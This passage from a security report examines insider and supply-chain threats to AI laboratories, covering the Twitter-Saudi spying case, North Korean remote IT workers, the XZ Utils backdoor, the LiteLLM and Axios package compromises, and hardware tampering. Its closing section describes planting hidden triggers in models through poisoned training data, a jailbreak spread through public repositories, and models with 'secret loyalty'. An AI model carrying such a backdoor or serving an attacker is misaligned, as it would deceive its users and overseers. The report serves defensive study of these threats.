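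The main weakness of a sweep is timing. If specialists come every 30 days and someone plants a recorder at a random moment, it stays in place for an average of 15 days before they find it. With five hours of meetings each working day, it would capture about 55 hours of conversation. An employee who hears about the next sweep can also remove the recorder beforehand and put it back afterwards. A quick daily look behind the furniture by someone who knows the room would shorten the average to half a day and cost very little. It would miss a microphone built into a wall, which a foreign intelligence service might use, so the lab would still need the specialists' visits.

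A laboratory could also test the whole sequence. The head of security could ask a volunteer without access to the executive rooms to find out where the leadership meets, enter one of the rooms and leave a harmless object behind the television. The test would show whether the door stopped the volunteer, whether anyone asked what they were doing there, and how long it took someone to find the object. It would need no hacking and almost no money. The object should not be a working recorder, because California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, and asking the executives for consent would reveal the test.

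## Employees recruited or placed by states: Twitter and North Korea's remote workers

In 2022, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. American courts have also sentenced several people for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at US companies under false names. By contrast, nobody has shown that a foreign state directed Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan.

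Abouammo was a recruited insider, since he already worked for Twitter when a Saudi official began asking him for favours. The North Korean remote workers are placed insiders, who take jobs to serve their government, mostly by sending it their pay.

### How a Saudi official recruited Abouammo

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), an opinion by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, gives the fullest account of what followed. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. During the visit he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

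Binasaker's requests began with ordinary business:

- After the tour, he asked for help in getting the prince's account verified, so that users would know it was real. An employee of the prince's foundation later complained about an impersonator. Dealing with such requests was part of Abouammo's job.
- In December 2014, at a Twitter meeting in London, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. Binasaker then emailed him a file on it.
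- Until February 2015, Abouammo repeatedly opened that account in an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. He also looked up a user whom Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.
- In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. He sent the same amount in July 2015 and again in January 2016, although Abouammo had left Twitter in May 2015.

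Abouammo admitted to the FBI that he had opened the critic's account but denied passing anything on. Investigators never recovered the two men's WhatsApp messages. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had handed over what he saw, but a "significant amount of circumstantial evidence" that he had.

At sentencing, the judge heard from the sister of a Red Cross worker who had mocked the Saudi government on Twitter. She said he had been held in solitary confinement and tortured because of his account, and he has since disappeared. The opinion does not link Abouammo to the man's account, but the testimony shows the danger critics can face when a government identifies them.

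Abouammo told the FBI that he felt bad about introducing a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to Saudi officials. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015 and afterwards repeatedly opened the same critic's account. Late that year, according to a New York Times article that the court summarises, someone warned Twitter that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Twitter questioned him about the look-ups. He then fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and took a job at the prince's foundation.

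Prosecutors charged both men in November 2019. They accuse Alzabarah, too, of giving Saudi officials nonpublic information about dissidents and other critics, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. An official quoted in the department's announcement of Abouammo's sentence called Alzabarah, the absent co-defendant, "even more culpable". But Alzabarah has not stood trial, and the accusations remain unproven.

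An employee who is questioned learns that they are under suspicion. A laboratory in Twitter's position should probably remove the employee's access and talk to the police before the interview, although it cannot stop the employee from leaving the country.

### The verdict and the appeals

In August 2022, after a two-week trial, the jury acquitted Abouammo on five counts and convicted him on six: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying a record. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which equals the price he had asked for the watch plus two of the three payments.

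A person commits the offence of acting as a foreign agent by acting in the US under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the attorney general. Economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, does not require that anyone gave instructions. Abouammo's conviction is therefore better evidence of state involvement than a conviction of Ding for economic espionage would have been.

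In October 2018, two FBI agents visited Abouammo at home in Seattle and asked about his payments from Binasaker. He said he had earned $100,000 as a consultant, went upstairs, and emailed them a falsified invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

Courts have since ruled on his case several times:

- In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence. The trial judge had calculated the victims' loss with an outdated measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).
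- In March 2025, the same court refused to hear the appeal again. Abouammo left prison in June, the month for which the trial court had scheduled a new sentencing hearing.
- On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction for the false invoice. He had made it in Seattle, so the trial on that charge should have taken place in Washington state. The judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

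The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect the other counts, including the foreign-agent conviction, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

### The steps of a recruitment

Intelligence officers typically recruit in four steps. They find someone with useful access, assess whether that person might help, make an approach, and then run the person by giving instructions, arranging payment and keeping the contact secret. The Twitter case fits these steps fairly well, though it is unclear how much Binasaker planned in advance.

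| Step | What happened at Twitter | What the employer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Binasaker met Abouammo on an office tour | An ordinary business visit |
| Assessing | He asked for help with verification and impersonators | Ordinary requests from an important user |
| Approaching | He gave Abouammo a watch and brought up the critic | Nothing, unless Abouammo declared the gift |
| Running | He sent a file and money, and Abouammo looked up users | Records of each look-up, but not the WhatsApp messages or the Lebanese account |
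| Extending | Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker | A second employee opening the same critic's account |

The first two steps looked like good customer service, because half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. Abouammo left clear traces only once he was looking up users. Twitter had those traces in its records from December 2014, but apparently didn't question Alzabarah until after the warning about a year later.

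Twitter could have required a case number for each look-up and had a second person check a sample of them. Abouammo had an excuse for opening some accounts because he handled complaints about impersonators. He would have found it harder to explain why he kept returning to one well-known critic.

Like Twitter, AI companies hold private information about their users. A user's conversations with a chatbot may reveal much more than a phone number does, so a government looking for its critics might recruit someone in customer support instead of a researcher. A laboratory that reserves its strictest controls for people who work with model weights could easily overlook that employee.

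### Why people agree to spy

The motives usually listed for spying are money, ideology, coercion and grievance. These motives matter to an employer partly because they leave different traces. Debts or sudden wealth may show up in a financial check, and a manager may notice a grievance. A check of Ana Montes's bank account would probably have revealed little, because she spied for Cuba out of conviction. Someone being coerced may want help but be afraid to ask, so a laboratory needs a way for staff to report threats without risking their jobs.

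Real cases often involve more than one motive. Abouammo took the watch and, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, $300,000. But he told the FBI that one reason he left Twitter was "mounting pressure" from Saudi government contacts. He had an obvious interest in appearing to be a victim, though it is plausible that someone who has accepted an expensive gift finds the next request harder to refuse.

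The payments were well within the $1 million that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate's operation (OC3), so a buyer would not need a state's budget to match them. An engineer at a leading laboratory may well earn more than $300,000 a year and be harder to tempt with money. This is less likely to be true of a contractor who answers users' complaints.

In November 2026, news reports described a possible case at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. According to National Herald's *From affair to espionage concerns*, the New York Times cited unnamed sources in reporting that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a businesswoman to collect information about the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang has admitted to an affair, but officials reportedly did not think he knew of any link to Chinese intelligence, according to The News International's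 *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip*. China denies the report, Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe secrets were compromised, and neither person was reported to face criminal charges. The case is not good evidence of how states recruit until a court or a published official finding supports the claim.

### How North Korean workers get hired

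North Korea's government earns money by having skilled programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies. They work from North Korea, China, Russia, and countries in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with foreign partners in July. Sanctions generally prevent companies from employing them, so the programmers pretend to be someone else.

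The case of Matthew Knoot, whom a court in Tennessee sentenced in May 2026, is typical. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how companies hired a man who used the identity of a real American, "Andrew M.", and sent his laptops to Knoot's home in Nashville. Knoot installed software that let a North Korean in China control the laptops remotely and do the work while appearing to be in Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000, of which Knoot received $15,100.

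Other workers use identities that Americans have knowingly lent. Three men pleaded guilty in November 2025 after letting workers abroad apply for jobs in their names. One was an active-duty soldier at the time, and two took drug tests for the workers, according to The Hacker News' *Five Plead Guilty in U.S. for Helping North Korean IT Workers* (2025). A Ukrainian who pleaded guilty at the same time had managed as many as 871 identities for sale or rent.

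This is why an ordinary background check often fails. It confirms that Andrew M. exists and has no criminal record, but not that he is the person who applied. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* that members of one scheme used background-check companies to choose whose identities to steal. Two of the scheme's helpers in the US, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, set up front companies to make the workers look like employees of American firms.

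Michael Barnhart of DTEX Systems, which sells protection against insider threats, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies vouch for North Korea's remote workers without knowing who they are. Some workers have taken jobs at subcontractors to reach bigger targets. A laboratory that carefully checks its own applicants might still give an account to a worker whom only an agency has checked.

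A company can look for warning signs during hiring and afterwards. The FBI lists the following, among others:

- an applicant who refuses video calls, or whose face does not match the photograph on their identity document
- signs that several people share one account
- an offer to work for less than the market rate
- a request for payment in cryptocurrency, or into an account in another person's name

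Honest applicants may also dislike cameras or need work badly enough to accept low pay, so the FBI advises suspicion when several signs appear together. It also recommends in-person interviews, but warns that workers sometimes send someone else to a meeting. An in-person interview therefore helps only if the employer later checks that the person who was interviewed is the one doing the job.

It is harder for a single company to notice that several employers are sending laptops to the same address. Knoot's neighbour could have seen the parcels arriving, but each employer knew only about its own laptop. The FBI can connect such cases, and companies could do more of this themselves by sharing suspicious addresses and accounts. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents as the second most important of the possible improvements to AI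 security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states.

### How large the schemes are

The Justice Department regularly announces new cases. The table shows four recent announcements.

| Announcement | US companies affected | Money raised for North Korea | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: five guilty pleas | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million | Identities of more than 18 Americans compromised |
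| April 2026: Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang sentenced | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least 80 stolen identities |
| May 2026: Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince sentenced | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | More than $1.5 million in clean-up costs |
| October 2026: one indictment, two arrests and a series of searches | More than 70 | About $3 million | 187 devices seized |

The April figures come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that in October the FBI went to more than 40 Texas homes that it knew or suspected were hosting laptops. Prosecutors charged 14 people, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud*. Most of the defendants have not been tried.

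The rows partly overlap, because Prince also appears among the guilty pleas of November 2025. Even with him counted twice, the schemes in the four cases raised only about $11 million over several years. A separate indictment alleges a scheme that made at least $88 million in six years, according to SecurityWeek's *Fraud & Identity Theft*. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury estimate that the total for 2024 alone was nearly $800 million. Either prosecutors have reached only a small part of the business or the Treasury's estimate is too high, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

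If the estimate is right, thousands of people are involved. US agencies say one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year. Even if every worker earned that much, it would take about 2,700 of them to make $800 million, and most presumably earn less.

### Stolen data and AI companies

Some of these workers take data as well as a salary. Workers in the scheme that the Wangs assisted gained access to employers' sensitive data and source code. One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used the company's laptop to access its files without permission and stole technical data, some of it marked as subject to US arms export controls. The Justice Department did not name the company. The case concerns military technology, not the weights of a leading AI model.

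The evidence about smaller AI firms is weaker. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes deceiving members of one group of workers to get into its chat channels. McKenzie alleges that an American staffing agency that offers start-ups engineers for AI automation is a front for the group. This is one researcher's account, and no court has tested it.

According to McKenzie, the group recruited one woman with no technical skills to attend interviews and meetings because of her spoken English, while other members did the technical work. Within days of arriving, she had an interview with a client's chief executive. If this is accurate, a company could interview an impressive candidate on video and learn almost nothing about the person who would write its code.

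Workers also use AI to get hired and avoid discovery. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security company Huntress found them using AI-generated video in interviews and ChatGPT to draft answers and messages. Awkward English was once a useful warning sign, but the FBI now cautions that language models can produce convincing profiles. AI companies could look for people using their products this way, although honest applicants may ask a chatbot for the same help with a covering letter.

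Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* reports that some workers, once discovered, have held stolen code and data hostage until the company paid. An employer that discovers such a worker should therefore cut off access before mentioning dismissal. Employers also have to check and repair their systems, which cost Knoot's victims more than $500,000, about twice what they had paid the worker.

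### What the income motive means for espionage

Most of these workers seem to want to stay employed. Huntress observes that they often do "the legitimate work they were hired to do". Prosecutors in the $88 million case allege that workers had to earn a minimum amount. A worker with such a quota has good reason to avoid copying files, which might attract attention, at least until the job is about to end.

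The North Korean schemes are less alarming as evidence of espionage than the number of companies involved might suggest. A worker who wants a salary can apply to hundreds of employers and take any job offered, whereas a spy who wants one laboratory's training methods has to get hired by that laboratory or one of its suppliers. The public figures also leave out failed applications, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a company's checks work.

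But the worker has the same access to files whatever the original motive. North Korea could tell a worker to copy something valuable, for its own use or to sell, and that worker would already have a laptop and a password. A richer state could use the same methods with more patience. It could send a real engineer under their own name and spend years building their career, which would avoid most of the warning signs on the FBI's list.

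RAND gave a crime syndicate its lowest score for placing a candidate, but the North Korean schemes got people into more than 100 companies with the help of Americans who sometimes earned only a few thousand dollars each. This suggests that placing someone in a remote contract job is fairly cheap. It does not refute RAND's score, because an account at a health-care firm is very different from access to a laboratory's weights.

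Stronger screening will probably help, but the workers adapt. According to the FBI's October warning, as reported in The AZB's *US Justice Department Targets North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*, they increasingly recruit Americans to get past screening, and some subcontract entire jobs to foreigners. Laboratories can at least require people who work on important systems to do so in the office, which would make the laptop arrangement useless for those jobs.

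### Why a phishing test misses both patterns

A simulated phishing email tests whether employees will click on a stranger's link or type their password into a fake page. It is a reasonable test for attacks that depend on stealing someone's access. Abouammo knew whom he was dealing with and used a tool that Twitter had given him. A North Korean remote worker also has a company account already, and might report the fake email promptly to help keep the job. A company could therefore get a perfect score on the test while employing both kinds of insider.

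A laboratory could test its hiring more directly. With the personnel director's consent, a tester could apply for a remote contract job using the identity of an outside volunteer. A second tester could attend the interview and a third could turn up on the first day, to see whether anyone notices the change. If an agency handles the hiring, it must also agree. Full-time recruitment may take longer than the intelligence phase of a TIBER-EU test, but contract hiring can be much faster, so this exercise might fit within such a test.

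The next test could begin after the laptop arrives. An employee who knows about the test could leave the laptop at a colleague's house and work on it remotely from another city, using only equipment that the security director has approved. This would show whether the laboratory's IT staff can tell that the employee is not where the laptop is.

The company could imitate the Twitter case by creating a few fictitious users and asking a volunteer in customer support to open their records several times a week without a reason. This would put no real customer's privacy at risk. If nobody has asked the volunteer for an explanation after a month, the company has a gap in its monitoring that it can fix fairly cheaply.

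## Compromised software suppliers: XZ Utils and the packages AI developers use

Unlike a North Korean remote worker, someone who contributes to open-source software can get code into an AI laboratory without passing a job interview. Most programmers build on open-source packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can read, copy and offer to improve. A large program can depend on hundreds of these packages, many of them maintained by volunteers. If an attacker gains control of a package, every company that installs the next version also installs the attacker's code, often automatically.

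### XZ Utils: a backdoor after two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Lasse Collin, a Finnish volunteer, maintained the tools for years in his spare time. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements.

In the spring of 2022, several accounts that nobody has linked to real people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin answered that he had struggled with his mental health and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He gave Tan more responsibility, and by March 2023 Tan was publishing new versions. The accounts may well have belonged to the same operation as Tan, though nobody has proved it.

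On 24 February 2024, Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. Tan had disguised part of the backdoor as test data. The instructions that unpacked it appeared only in the finished download, not in the public source code where other programmers would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads the XZ library, and there the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands without a password.

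Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance. He was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the bad version had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux. It had not reached the stable editions that most companies run, though it might have if the backdoor had slowed logins slightly less.

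Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and no government appears to have said who was responsible. The timestamps on Tan's changes mostly fit a time zone that includes China, and a few fit Eastern Europe or the Middle East, but anyone can fake timestamps by changing a computer's clock. Many security researchers suspect a state because the operation took skill and patience.

The amount of work does not show whether a state or a criminal group was behind the backdoor. One engineer working full time from Tan's first contribution to the backdoor would have put in about 28 months. RAND's crime syndicate (OC3), with ten professionals for several months, has at least that much labour available. Criminals would not usually wait more than two years for any return, which makes a state more likely, but this is weak evidence and does not point to a particular country.

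Tan was in effect an insider placed in a project that had no personnel department. Collin had no practical way to check who Tan was, and most of the companies that relied on Collin's work had never spoken to him.

### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

In 2026, criminals did something similar in weeks, because they stole maintainers' credentials instead of earning their trust. One chain of thefts began with Trivy, a security scanner, and reached Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

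The link between the two was LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program switch between AI providers. It often has access to a company's keys for those providers, which makes it a good place to steal credentials. The attack went as follows:

- On 1 March, Aqua, the company behind Trivy, disclosed an earlier attack. It replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once, and later explained that the attacker could have used an old one to read the new ones.
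- On 19 March, the attackers compromised Trivy itself.
- LiteLLM's developers automatically ran Trivy to check their own code for flaws. The malicious scanner could read the passwords they used to publish new versions.
- On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published the first of two malicious versions of LiteLLM.
- Between 24 and 30 March, an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems and downloaded data.

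The dates for Trivy come from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The last step comes from Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts whose personal information the intruder took. Mercor wrote that the LiteLLM malware had enabled the access, and that the company had "quickly detected and blocked the activity". By Mercor's own dates, detecting and blocking it took up to six days. The malicious versions were gone from the public package store on the first day, but their removal did not shut out an intruder who had already used them to get in.

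Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the malicious code because it disrupted his computer when he loaded the package. The XZ backdoor was also noticed because it disturbed someone's computer. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the period at about three hours and reports that the package normally gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At a steady rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Many of those would have been older, harmless versions, so the number of victims was lower.

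The laboratories' losses are less clear. Information about their data selection, labelling and training strategies may have been exposed, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI began to investigate whether outsiders had seen its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have more than four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor had not confirmed this. Mercor's June letter dealt with personal information, so it does little to show whether any laboratory's methods leaked.

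If they did, the attackers obtained algorithmic insights without accessing a laboratory's network. For a crime syndicate, RAND scored "suppliers that hold information" at 2 and outside code at 4. This attack used outside code to reach a supplier that held information, so the score of 2 may be a little too low.

### The group accused of the attacks

Researchers blame a group called TeamPCP for the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM. Krebs (2026) explains in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the group hides malicious code in a programming tool, steals credentials from the programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to tamper with the tools these programmers make, which can then spread the attack to others. Otto (2026) reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that more than 1,000 organisations were compromised.

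Australian police charged two men in August 2026, alleging that both were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The men are presumed innocent. The police describe organised crime, not work for a state, though researchers at the security company Aikido found that the group used a program that wiped computers in Iran. There is no obvious way to make money from that, and a company that found only this program might have suspected a very different culprit, such as a state.

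### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI itself ran malicious code from outside packages twice in spring 2026, and published an account each time.

The first involved Axios, a package that helps programs request data over the internet and usually has over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions, which were available for about three hours. During that time, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

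OpenAI used this process to sign its Mac programs, including the ChatGPT app. Computers use digital signatures to check that a program comes from a particular developer. A thief with OpenAI's signing certificate could have made a malicious program look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate because of when it ran, but the company replaced the certificate and asked all its Mac users to update their OpenAI apps.

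The second attack, in May, was part of a wave that security researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. It affected more than 170 packages in the registry where JavaScript programmers get code. It also affected a package that programmers use to connect to models from the French company Mistral, so attackers could reach an AI developer's customers through software published under the developer's own name.

Malicious code from one of the packages, TanStack, ran on two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used it to reach some internal source code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates, which OpenAI replaced again. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or taken customer data or other intellectual property.

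These are OpenAI's own conclusions, though it hired an outside investigations firm both times. It also disclosed facts that reflect badly on it, which makes its accounts somewhat more credible. After the Axios attack, it began introducing settings that stop computers from installing brand-new packages. Six weeks later, the two employees' computers still did not have these settings, which OpenAI acknowledged would have blocked the malicious package.

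Google's security researchers attribute the Axios attack to a group they link to North Korea and believe is after money. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) bases the attribution on similarities between the malicious program and an older one, and on internet infrastructure the group had used before. The evidence is fairly detailed, but the finding is a company's, not a court's or a government's. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, declined to comment when Nextgov/FCW's *North Korea-linked hackers suspected in Axios open-source hijack, Google analysts say* (2026) appeared.

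Attackers often begin by deceiving a package's trusted maintainer. The Record reports that Amazon studied several package attacks by hackers linked to North Korea and found this in every one. A laboratory can train its own staff to recognise such deception, but it has no authority over a volunteer whose package it uses.

### Why a test with an agreed scope misses these attacks

Consent is one obstacle. A laboratory that wanted to test the whole route that led to Mercor would have needed permission from Mercor, LiteLLM and Aqua, and it may not have known that Aqua's scanner was involved. As with the banks' tests, testers cannot attack a supplier without permission. The attackers did not need permission, so they chose whichever supplier was weakest.

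The malicious code also arrives in a way the company has approved. Testers look for ways to break in, but here the company's own computers download the attacker's code from a supplier they trust. Scanners for known flaws cannot recognise a backdoor that nobody has discovered. Testers even increase the risk slightly, because they report outdated software as a weakness and recommend prompt updates. That is usually good advice, but the companies that followed it fastest on 24 March were the most likely to install the malicious LiteLLM.

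Penetration tests can also miss a compromised package because of when they take place. Testers who examined a laboratory's copy of LiteLLM on 23 March would have found nothing wrong. A 12-week red-team exercise that began on 1 December 2023 would have ended the day before Tan released the XZ backdoor. Even testers working in March 2024 would have seen a compression library that worked, because the backdoor responded only to someone with the right key.

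But a test can still find the weakness that makes a bad package dangerous. OpenAI traced the Axios incident to two settings in its own system. The process accepted whichever version currently had a certain label, instead of one exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. A tester with permission to read those settings in early March could have reported both, and fixing them would have taken very little work.

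Dholakia and Jaff list comparable faults at LiteLLM. The developers ran all the steps for checking and publishing the software in one shared environment, where permanent publishing passwords were available, and had not fixed the scanner to a particular version. A test of the laboratory's assembly process would assume that one package is malicious. The testers could add a harmless package and see which passwords it can read and whether it can contact outside servers. They would not need a supplier's permission, because they would alter only the laboratory's own copy.

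### Defences and their gaps

Several defences would have helped in at least some of these cases.

| Defence | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Lists every package in a program, so a company can quickly see whether it is affected | Any package that nobody has yet reported as malicious |
| Pinned versions | Keep a program on one exact version until someone decides to change it | A malicious version that someone chooses in good faith |
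| Waiting period for new versions | Gives others time to discover a problem | Backdoors that stay hidden for longer than the wait |
| Signatures and records of origin | Show who published a package and that nobody has altered it since | Malicious code published through the genuine developer's system |
| Reproducible builds | Let outsiders check that a finished program matches its source code | Malicious code in the source itself |
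| Isolated build systems | Limit what a malicious tool can read or steal | An attacker who can get a release approved in the normal way |

An inventory is most useful when someone finds a compromised package. When researchers discovered the malicious Mistral package in May, LiteLLM could tell its users that it did not contain that package and that they did not need to act. Without an inventory, a company with thousands of programs might take days to find out whether any of them contain the package, while the intruder uses the stolen passwords.

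Waiting seems to take the least effort of these defences for the protection it gives. The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were available for a few hours at most, so a company that waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided both, but not the XZ backdoor, which remained hidden for 34 days.

If every company waited, fewer people would run the new version and notice odd behaviour, as McMahon and Freund did. Automatic scanners may make up for much of this. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that one detected the malicious Axios release about six minutes after it was published. OpenAI's system still installed it before the package store removed it.

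Waiting also delays repairs for real flaws. This is a bigger problem now that attackers can use AI to work out from a published repair how to attack everyone who has not installed it. LiteLLM (2026) gave this reason for planning to send the most urgent repairs privately to organisations first. A sensible rule would probably make most updates wait but let a named person approve an urgent one sooner. That person has to check with the developer, because an attacker could try to make a malicious update look urgent.

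Signatures give less protection than many buyers probably assume. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes how, after the March attack, LiteLLM separated its security scans from its release system, stopped using permanent passwords for one of its main package stores and began to sign its releases. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" another malicious version. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had used stolen access tokens to submit and approve the change. Because the signature was real, checking it would have falsely reassured users.

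This also shows a gap in the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. One attacker with two people's credentials can give both approvals, and a computer cannot detect the difference. Requiring each person to touch a physical security key for each release would make this harder, because an attacker cannot copy the key over the internet.

Records of origin identify the system that built a package and the source it used. They have a similar limit, because a record may be accurate even when that system is compromised. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, the malicious code in the May attacks could generate valid records of this kind.

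Reproducible builds would have only partly protected against the XZ backdoor. With this technique, several people build a program separately and compare the results, which exposes tampering on any one person's computer. But everyone who built XZ from Tan's official download would have produced the same backdoor. Comparing that download with the public source code would have revealed the extra instructions, though a reviewer would still have had to understand what they did.

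### Tampered hardware

States have tampered with hardware. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold governments cipher machines with deliberate weaknesses. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the agencies' role. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Hezbollah had good reason to be careful about its equipment, so its failure to detect the explosives suggests that a buyer's ordinary checks are not enough.

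The evidence that technology companies have received tampered hardware is much weaker. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and that some had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered circuit board. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. No public case appears to involve altered AI chips at a leading laboratory.

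A penetration test would be unlikely to find such a chip, because testers interact with a computer through its software and a hidden circuit can stay inactive until it receives a signal. Specialists can compare a few machines with the manufacturer's design, sometimes by taking them apart, but a laboratory that buys tens of thousands of chips cannot take them all apart and still use them. It can inspect machines at random and buy from more than one supplier. These precautions make it riskier for an attacker to alter many machines, but they are less useful against a single altered machine.

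### Altered training data and models

AI laboratories also depend on outsiders for training data. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can add to it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because the model scores badly in tests.

Researchers have shown that a simple trigger, such as a phrase, can set off hidden behaviour in a model. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and these models are small compared with the leading ones, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model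 harm its users.

It does show why checking samples of the data is not a good defence. If 250 of a laboratory's billion training documents are malicious and its staff read a million at random, they have only about a 22% chance of seeing a malicious one, and they would still have to recognise it.

There has also been at least one demonstration outside a laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then bypass the model's restrictions, according to Banerjee and Aarne. One person did this without breaking into DeepSeek. But making a model spy is harder than making it ignore its restrictions, which many users do just by typing a clever request.

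Banerjee and Aarne describe two more serious possibilities. The first is a model with a "secret loyalty", which would work for an attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. In early 2026, they judged that models were not yet capable enough to scheme in this way but might be soon. For the second, they imagine Chinese intelligence officers poisoning a coding model in 2028 so that it writes flawed software for American users. Both seem plausible given what attackers can already do on a small scale, but there is no public evidence that a state has done either.

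IARPA, the US government's research agency for intelligence, has spent several years on ways to detect hidden triggers. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Investigators can look for unusual patterns in a model's weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. They can also work backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the hidden response, which was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computing power. The report considers traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs.

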